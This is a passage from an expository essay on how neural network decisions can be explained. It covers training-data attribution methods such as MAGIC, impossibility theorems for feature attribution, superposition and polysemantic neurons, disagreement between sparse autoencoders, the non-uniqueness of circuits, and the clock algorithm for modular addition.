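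An influence score of this kind can show that the network handles a certain training photograph and the grey ship in similar ways, since unlearning one makes it worse at the other. The score is useful for finding mislabelled training examples, but it does not show that the ship's label would have been different without the training photograph. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped version for language models, where retraining would take far too much computation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests estimates for whole groups of examples against the proximal response rather than against retraining, so good agreement there is little evidence of what retraining would do.

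### Following one training run backwards

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do without the inverse. They fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same data always produce the same network. The final loss on the grey ship is then a function of how much each training example counts. MAGIC calculates the function's slope for each example by working back from the last training step to the first and adding up the example's contribution at each step.

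Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step uses example A, with the label 1, and moves the weight to 0.5. The second uses example B, with the label 3, and moves it to 1.75. The slope of the final weight is 1.25 for B and 0.25 for A, because the first step moved the weight by 0.5 and the second step halves any earlier change. The method therefore predicts a final weight of 0.5 without B and 1.5 without A, and both predictions are exactly right. Without either example, the weight would stay at 0, but the method predicts 1.75 − 1.25 − 0.25 = 0.25 because adding the separate effects leaves out how the two examples interact.

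Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, retraining, and comparing the actual loss on a test photograph with the predicted loss. They repeated this for many random subsets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, known as the *linear datamodeling score*, was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. The older methods were at some disadvantage because they predict the average over many random seeds, and the test used one fixed seed. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 with 1% of the fine-tuning data removed, and the other methods did no better than guessing.

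The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the data. The method also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's importance roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training programs do not meet this condition. One remedy is to treat the weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the result then leaves out whatever the network learned before that. Each test case takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For the small ResNet in the CIFAR-10 test, this was about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which is practical for a disputed decision.

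MAGIC gives the best support for an explanation of the form "in this training run, without these 500 photographs, the loss on the grey ship would have been this much higher". But the evidence comes from random groups of photographs, and it is weaker for groups chosen because their members resemble one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that examples can have the same individual scores but quite different joint effects. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual practice of listing the highest-scoring examples.

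### Averaging over random seeds

The same training photographs might have had a different effect with another random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In one experiment, a curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that measures only changes in the average would miss the second point's importance.

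They also found a justification for influence functions that does not require the loss to have a single lowest point. Over a long enough training run, the effect of an example approaches the value given by the classical formula with a *pseudoinverse*, which inverts the curvature where there is some and ignores the flat directions. The formula can't account for a remainder along the flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, this remainder hardly affected the predictions, and the formula's estimates reached a correlation of about 90% with those from the full run. The proof assumes that the loss of the removed example has no slope along the flat directions, and that training settles quickly enough once it is near a minimum. These assumptions are much weaker than the original ones, but the experiments used small networks.

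Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the poor results for single removals come mostly from noise. Suppose the score for "ship" varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one photograph shifts its average by 0.001. Measuring this shift with a standard error half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the photograph and another 80,000 without it, so a correct formula could seem to fail in a test with ten runs.

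Recent work tries to make the tests fairer. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares predictions with the expected output over many seeds and corrects the score for the noise in a limited number of runs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that a method that better matches noisy retraining results may not be better at retrieving the relevant training documents. For models too large to retrain repeatedly, *Bergson* offers a substitute test that uses invented facts to check whether a method finds the training texts that imply a given statement.

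If the most influential training photographs all contain both a hull and water, even a perfect method of this type could not show which one the network relied on.

### Equal inputs and opposite explanations

Shapley values are one kind of *feature attribution*, which gives each input number a share of the output. For a linear model, the natural share for each input is its value times its weight.

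The earlier example of income and savings becomes more extreme if two inputs are always equal in the data. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99) then give the same prediction for every case. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and the attributions are as follows.

| Weights | Share of the first input | Share of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (100, −99) | 100 | −99 |

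All of these models fit the training data equally well, because they differ only in how they respond to unequal inputs, and the data contain none. During training, the slope of the loss is always the same for both weights, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5), while weights that start at (0.3, −0.2) end at (0.75, 0.25). In the second model, the two inputs get different attributions only because the random starting weights were different. Ordinary training would not lead to (100, −99), since the starting weights would have to be 199 apart.

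*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in general that no ranking of strongly related features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. In the example, a ranking faithful to the model (1, 0) puts the first input on top, and one faithful to (0, 1) puts the second on top. A ranking that stays the same for both models must leave the inputs tied.

### Slopes in directions where the data do not vary

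This can happen even when the two inputs are not equal. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an applicant's taxes are always 40% of income. A score of 0.1 × income then equals taxes − 0.3 × income, so income can count for or against the applicant without changing any decision.

Photographs have a similar structure on a larger scale. Most grids of 2,352 numbers look like noise, and real photographs probably fill only a thin, curved surface within the space of all grids. Training determines how the scores change along this surface but leaves the slopes in other directions largely unconstrained. Many attribution methods rely on slopes, and most directions lead off the surface. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier, there is another that gives the same outputs on the surface but has almost any slopes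 we choose. If photographs vary in only 50 independent ways, the slopes can match any target with an average squared error of at most 50/2,352, or about 0.02, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

The theorem only shows that such pairs of classifiers exist, and the attributions of networks trained in the ordinary way may differ far less. It matters most when someone offers an attribution as proof that a model is fair, since two models can make identical decisions and have attributions that look very different.

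As a remedy, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of an attribution that lies along the data surface. In the example with equal inputs, this turns the slopes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99) into (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. The new attribution correctly describes what happens when both inputs rise together, but it no longer shows which input the model uses, which may be what the person wanted to know. The same problem arises if every ship in the training data has water around it. A person who asks whether the network relied on the hull or the water is asking about ships without water. The trained network will give an output for such images, but the training data don't determine what that output is.

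### What attributions cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that many users consider desirable. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. It is *linear* if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

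A user might want to know whether a small increase in some feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any such pair of possible behaviours near the input, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to distinguish them better than random guessing. In their notation,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the probability that the rule correctly recognizes the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both refer to the worst model of each kind. A coin toss gets 0.5 for both.

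An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature's current value is 0 and the baseline consists of the values −5 and 5. By completeness, the attribution is the output at 0 minus the average of the outputs at −5 and 5. If the output is 0 at the current value and −2 at both baseline values, the attribution is 2, whether the model's curve is rising or falling as it passes through 0. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

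The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to vary freely outside that range. Moderately sized networks that replace negative numbers with zero can meet the second assumption whether or not they have more weights than training examples, so the result doesn't depend on surplus weights.

A method can lack a worst-case guarantee and still work well on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different seeds and varied single features of 20 test examples by up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and at finding features that barely affected it. Simple slopes and other local methods did better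 on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image test was unusually hard, though, because each feature was a single pixel, which people seldom ask about.

The theorem still allows several kinds of explanation. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and in any model that has slopes, the slopes correctly describe the effect of small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. To find out whether the label "ship" depends on the water, one could put the same hull on a hundred other backgrounds, without needing a formula for dividing up the score. If the label changes for 90 of them, the water was important to this network.

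Testing a network on edited images requires only its outputs, so this method works with any number of weights. But someone has to think of the right change to test, and careless editing can leave visible edges around a ship's hull that affect the label. The result also applies only to changes like those tested. A network that still recognizes the ship in front of a harbour wall might not recognize it in a dry dock.

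## Can a decision be read from the weights and activations?

Experiments with edited photographs use only the network's inputs and outputs, but everything inside the network can be read too. One can print out every weight and, for any photograph, every *activation*, the value a unit produces for that input. The network with one layer of 512 hidden units that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needs 1,209,344 multiplications to score the grey ship. Someone doing one multiplication per second nonstop would finish in 14 days and know exactly how the score for "ship" was calculated, but would probably still have no idea which property of the photograph mattered.

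Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". A programmer who writes a spam filter can name a variable "number of links", but nobody has named the network's 512 units. Anyone who wants to explain the network from the inside has to work out suitable names after training and show that they are right.

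### Different weights, same function

The order of the units in a layer has no effect on the output. If units 5 and 300 swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer's 512 units can be ordered in 512 × 511 × … × 1, or about 10^1166, ways, and all give the same scores for every possible photograph. The network with three such layers has about 10^3500 equivalent orderings.

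Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also mention rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions, which gives infinitely many more weight settings with identical outputs.

A single weight therefore means very little. If the weight from a certain pixel to unit 5 is 0.3, it would be 3 in one equivalent network and 0.03 in another, and in a third it would belong to unit 300. But if unit 5's outgoing weight is 2, the product along this path is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and it stays 0.6 when the weights are rescaled to, for example, 3 and 0.2. The same photographs also still activate the unit. An explanation based on these products and photographs holds for every equivalent setting of the weights.

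Like rescaling, reordering units is possible whether or not a network has more weights than training examples. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Neurons with several meanings

One could instead look at which photographs activate each unit, which interpretability researchers usually call a neuron. If every neuron stood for one feature, such as "has a hull", explaining the network fully would be as feasible as describing all its neurons and their connections, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

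Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in a ResNet-50 image classifier. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) mentions an older example, a neuron that responds to car bodies and two types of animal faces. If the neuron for lipstick and boars is active, that alone doesn't show which of the two the network has detected.

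A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks with artificial features, varying how often each feature occurred. When features were present in at least half of the inputs, every feature had its own neuron. At frequencies between about 20% and 50%, three features shared two of the neurons. At 15%, five features shared three neurons.

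A simplified version of the code uses two neurons to represent three features. Feature A adds 1 to both neurons. Feature B adds 1 to the first neuron and subtracts 1 from the second, and feature C does the reverse. Negative totals become zero.

| Features present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |

Each feature has its own pattern, although each neuron responds to two features. The code fails when B and C occur together, because they cancel. If B and C occur independently, this happens in 1% of inputs when each is present in 10% of them, and in 25% when each is present in half. So it makes sense for rare features to share neurons.

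A larger layer can represent many more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few occur at once. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only 1/√512, or about 0.044. If ten features are present at full strength, they typically disturb the reading of an eleventh by about √10 × 0.044 ≈ 0.14, which is small compared with the value of 1 that the eleventh would have if present.

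Superposition comes from having too few neurons, not too many weights. Adding a third neuron would give the network more weights, but A, B and C could then each have their own neuron. In this respect, a larger network should be easier to read, contrary to what step 5 of the argument suggests.

Spare neurons do not guarantee this, however. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found polysemantic neurons even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Because the starting weights are random, one neuron may happen to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes. Their networks had a penalty on activations that tends to concentrate each feature in a single neuron, so this neuron can end up responsible for both. In their example, one feature makes the neuron's value positive and the other makes it negative, so later weights can still tell them apart. With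 n features and m neurons, they expect about

n² / 4m

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and their experiments roughly matched the formula. Each training input contained only one feature, so sharing a neuron did no harm. Shared neurons might be rarer if the features often occurred together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Neurons can also be polysemantic because the features lie at an angle to them. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. If the first feature has strength 2 and the second is absent, the activations are (1.2, 1.6). Their dot product with the first direction is 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, and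 with the second it is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, so anyone who knows the directions can read both features exactly.

Some apparent mixtures may also come from the way researchers measure them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines neurons that are active for both meanings of "bank", lender and riverside. Standard measures count this as two unrelated concepts in one neuron. In models with 110 million to 70 billion weights, the active neurons overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Part of the overlap therefore comes from neurons that respond to the word "bank" itself.

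### Do feature-finding tools agree?

If the features are directions, one has to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites a list of activations, a, as a sum of directions:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

There are usually more directions than neurons, but for any one input nearly all the strengths z are zero. In the simplest version, training minimizes

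squared error of the sum + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the strengths cannot be negative, each direction has length 1, and λ sets how strongly the method favours short descriptions. In the example with two neurons and three features, the activations (1, 1) could be the sum of the directions for B and C, with strengths that add up to 2. They could also be a single direction halfway between, with a strength of 1.41. The penalty favours the single direction, which is correct here because it represents feature A.

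Zhao notes that if two features always occur together, a method that only reconstructs activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. A ship's hull and the water around it would be such a pair if every ship in the data were on water and all open water in the data had a ship on it.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether two sparse autoencoders would find the same features. They trained both on one layer of a Pythia language model with 160 million weights, using the same text in the same order. Each had 32,768 features, and only the random seeds differed. They then paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if the two directions were within about 46 degrees of each other, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the activations. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder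 had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders trained with different seeds on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%.

Some features without a counterpart were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words.

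The language model was identical in each comparison, so the disagreement came from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local minima in an autoencoder's loss. Autoencoders trained with the penalty described above agreed more than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Longer training increased agreement, while adding features reduced it.

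Paulo and Belrose conclude that these features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Two analysts could therefore describe the activations well and still explain the same output with different features. An analyst who tells a customer that a feature caused a decision should check that changing the feature changes the output.

### More than one circuit

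A feature shows what a network represents at one point. To explain a whole computation, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that can carry it out without the rest. They often find the circuit first and then interpret its parts.

A small example shows why there may be more than one. Suppose a network has to say "yes" if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1 and the other is 0. It has four neurons:

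| Neuron | Value (0 if negative) | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a − b | 0.5 |
| 2 | b − a | 0.5 |
| 3 | a + b − 1 | −1 |
| 4 | a + b | 0.5 |

The network outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. An output above 0.25 counts as "yes", so the network is always right.

One way to look for circuits is to set some of the neurons to zero and check whether the rest still give the right answers. Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six pass. Two of these have no unnecessary neurons, and they use different methods. Neurons 1 and 2 check whether the inputs differ, while neurons 3 and 4 count the ones and subtract the excess if there are two.

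The second circuit also has more than one interpretation. Neuron 4 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it could be a counter or a signal that at least one input is 1. The circuit computes either "the count is one" or "at least one, but not both", depending on the interpretation. The two descriptions are equivalent for these inputs.

Two neurons would have been enough for this task, so the second circuit exists only because the network has spare neurons. To that extent, extra capacity makes a network harder to explain, because it leaves room for several mechanisms at once.

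*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a systematic study of this problem. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues examined small networks trained on toy tasks, for which they could list every candidate explanation. Explanations were generally not unique, because several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) had already noted that researchers can find different circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis.

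### Changing an answer in a language model

Yavuz asked a similar question about pretrained language models, starting from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Its researchers gave the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The group affected the answer, but the demonstration did not show whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether other neurons could have had the same effect.

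Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

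| Model | Questions tested | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* answer | Questions where two separate subsets each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 neurons | 7 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The selected groups had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much weaker ones on other questions.

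Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the scores for the right answer and for the intermediate one. Of the 15 flipped answers with a margin below 4, 13 had separate subsets that each flipped the answer, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this finding is tentative.

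Simple addition could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 include two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. In both cases many groups tie for smallest, but there is only one list of the 12 contributions. The real effects were close to additive, so such a list would have summarized them fairly well.

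In a separate experiment, Yavuz found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but showed no sign of carrying information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two capitals, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. A comparison with random neurons is therefore not enough to show that the selected neurons encode "Paris".

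These experiments are small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and at most 1.7 billion weights in each model. The subsets are minimal only relative to the 12 neurons selected, and they show how to change an answer rather than how the model computes it. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated two-step questions also lowered the margin substantially. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. Language models usually have far more training tokens than weights, so alternative circuits do not seem to require more weights than data.

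### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Testing every subset of neurons quickly becomes impossible, because a layer of 512 neurons has about 10^154 subsets and a circuit may extend over many layers. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as testing neurons one at a time and keeping the most important ones. This can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that an "intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness" remains even if one removes many other obstacles to understanding circuits. They also proved that the task is inapproximable, which means that even a nearly optimal answer is hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied similar analysis to the searches that interpretability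 researchers want to run, and found that many of them are intractable too. They did this partly because they were concerned about whether existing shortcuts scale to large networks and return faithful circuits.

Proofs of this kind usually concern the worst case, like the theorem in classical learning theory that some data source makes learning hopeless. They imply that no efficient method works for every network. A network trained on photographs may have enough structure to make the search easier, and an analyst can learn something useful without finding the smallest circuit. For example, an analyst who proposes a circuit of 40 neurons for the label "ship" can test it on 10,000 photographs with 10,000 runs, even if a circuit of 35 neurons exists. The difficulty of the search depends on the number of components to choose from, not on the number of training examples.

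### When several descriptions are acceptable

Different explanations of the same network can all be true. The network with four neurons contains both circuits. For the input a = 1, b = 0, each contributes 0.5 to the output, and either alone would have been enough for a "yes". These facts completely explain the decision. Reporting one circuit would be misleading only if it implied that the network depends on that circuit alone.

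Further tests can also settle some differences. The input a = b = 0.5 distinguishes the two circuits, which the four original inputs could not do. Neurons 1 and 2 are both 0, so the first circuit alone would give the answer "no". Neuron 3 is 0 and neuron 4 is 1, so the second circuit alone would output 0.5, which means "yes". The full network gives the same output and answer as the second circuit. If two descriptions agree for every input and every change to the neurons, there is little reason to choose between them except convenience.

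Yavuz suggests that researchers studying a group of neurons should not only compare it with random neurons but also replace its activations with those from other questions. They should also report how many neurons are enough for the effect and how large the model's margin was before the intervention. Readers could then see how much an explanation depends on the particular group the researchers selected, although explanations would still not be unique.

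### Do different networks learn the same things?

If separately trained networks arrive at similar features, the choice between descriptions may be less arbitrary, and findings about one network may carry over to another. Simon and colleagues cite shared representations as part of their evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between image models and language models.

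*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the original comparison with 1,024 images and matching texts, using 204 pairs of models, each with an image model and a language model. One way to measure local similarity is to find the ten images whose activations in the image model are closest to those of a given image, do the same for its text in the language model, and count how many of the ten neighbours match. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of activations across all the examples.

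Researchers have found that large models can look alike by chance. The CKA score for two unrelated sets of activations rises with the ratio of neurons to examples. Studies also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The neighbour measure has a much lower baseline, since unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours (10 out of 1,023).

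To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the scores each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity above the level typical of shuffled data. This correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore seem to be more alike in which examples they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in distances or overall arrangement.

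Later work supports the view that the answer depends on the measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement between models weakens as the similarity measure requires a closer match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't affect the neighbour measure, which is an advantage. For the same reason, the measure cannot show which neurons a network uses or how the network combines them. Two classifiers might place the grey ship among the same ten photographs but use different circuits to do so.

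## Is the number of weights itself the obstacle?

An analyst can test every subset of 12 neurons, but a large network has millions or billions of weights. If its behaviour depends on most of them, a correct explanation could be too long for anyone to follow. Someone who accepts this has a reason to believe step 5 of the argument even without steps 1 to 4.

### What a network knows may have no short description

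The strongest version of this idea is about knowledge more than about the count of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students learn to understand such code. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. Their argument rests on four premises:

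- people have so far understood complicated systems only through compact descriptions;
- a network that does well at a complex task must contain a great deal of information about the world;
- much of this information cannot be compressed, because it follows from no general rule;
- a description that leaves much of it out no longer does the task well.

Any description that still works would then be too long to understand.

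Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system that knows them all has to store them separately. Another example compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, and Lillicrap and Kording expect that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones would still matter a lot.

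They also say that success would look like an "intermediate language" in which engineers could write a powerful image classifier without training it. This is a demanding standard, since most people understand things they couldn't build from scratch. They leave open whether anyone will meet it for a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that researchers might also look for a proof that nobody can.

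In the meantime, they recommend studying how networks learn, which they consider the part people understand best. The five-step argument takes almost the opposite view, starting from the mystery of training and inferring that the finished network is a mystery too. The two views are compatible only because "understanding training" can mean either knowing what each line of the training code does or knowing why the resulting network predicts well, and someone can know the first without knowing the second.

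The argument applies to networks whether or not they are overparameterized, because none of its four premises involves the number of training examples. For example, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on 1,875 tokens per weight, and it presumably stores a lot of information about balloons.

It also concerns the network as a whole. No short text contains every fact in an encyclopedia, but a reader can still look up the entry on ships. Likewise, the label for one photograph may depend on only a small part of what a classifier has learned. Finding that part is harder than looking up an entry, because the same neuron can help represent many features, which is called superposition.

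### Small files and readable files

People routinely compress networks, which is an objection to the view that the number of weights is the obstacle. Compression bounds depend on this, and Lotfi and colleagues stored a classifier of handwritten digits in 0.38 kilobytes. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the compressed versions are not understandable either, and that networks trained on ImageNet cannot readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

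The digit classifier supports their reply. Its tiny file lists steps along random directions in weight space, so each number in the file changes all the network's weights. An analyst would have to unpack the file and examine the full network to find out how one of these numbers affects a digit's label. Isola's filing cabinet is the opposite, a description that may be very long but that anyone can read.

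However, the network can't store a large collection of unrelated facts, because the file is only about 3,000 bits long. The argument from incompressible knowledge therefore fails for this network, even though the file doesn't explain how the network works.

### A network that adds on a clock

A network with many surplus weights and a simple task is useful for testing whether surplus weights make a network unreadable. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their network used 113 "hours", so 100 + 63 = 50.

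The network's published dimensions give a total of 226,688 weights: 14,976 for representing the inputs and their positions, 65,536 for attention (the step that passes information between positions), 131,712 for a layer of 512 neurons, and 14,464 for the output. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) gives about 3,830 examples for the same kind of split. The network therefore has 59 weights per example, compared with 33 for the small Inception network.

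The trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles. On a clock with 12 hours, it would work as follows.

1. Place each number on a circle. One hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which gives (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.

2. Add the angles with two standard identities:

   cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

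   sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

   These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2.

3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c). The answer 2 gets 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1. The highest score wins.

On a single circle with 113 positions, the right answer would barely stand out, scoring 1 while its neighbours scored 0.998. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions apart instead of one. It then adds the five scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5, its neighbours about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.6.

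Nanda and colleagues noticed periodic patterns in the weights, then tested the explanation by changing the network. The table compares the loss after each change with the unchanged network's loss of 0.00000024.

| Change | Loss, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons by simple trigonometric formulas | 1.03 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' values that the explanation uses | 0.5 |
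| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.3 |
| Replace the scores by a sum of five cosines | 0.2 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | about 22 million |

Guessing at random would give about 20 million. The network therefore fails without the parts named in the explanation, and does slightly better without the others. Few explanations of neural networks have passed tests this strict. The explanation also accounts for individual answers. The network answers 50 to 100 + 63 because, on each of the five circles, the angles for 100 and 63 add up to the angle for 50.

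The surplus weights did matter during training. The network first memorized its training sums and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the trigonometric method had been developing since about pass 1,400. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers between about passes 9,400 and 14,000. The jump did not happen without weight decay or some other regularizer. The network had 226,688 weights throughout, but it was both accurate and fairly easy to interpret only at the end.

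The paper's claim to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm is slightly overstated. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) objects that the paper describes the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The test that replaced 433 neurons with formulas also left the other 79 unchanged, so it does not show what those 79 contribute.

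### A different way to do the same sum

A slightly different transformer can use another method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied how much the networks could use attention. With normal attention, their example network used the method described above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it treated all positions alike, the network used a method they call the Pizza.

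The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. For 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25), a point inside the circle at an angle of 210°. This is half the sum of the two points' angles, 270° and 150°, so doubling it gives 420°. That is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2.

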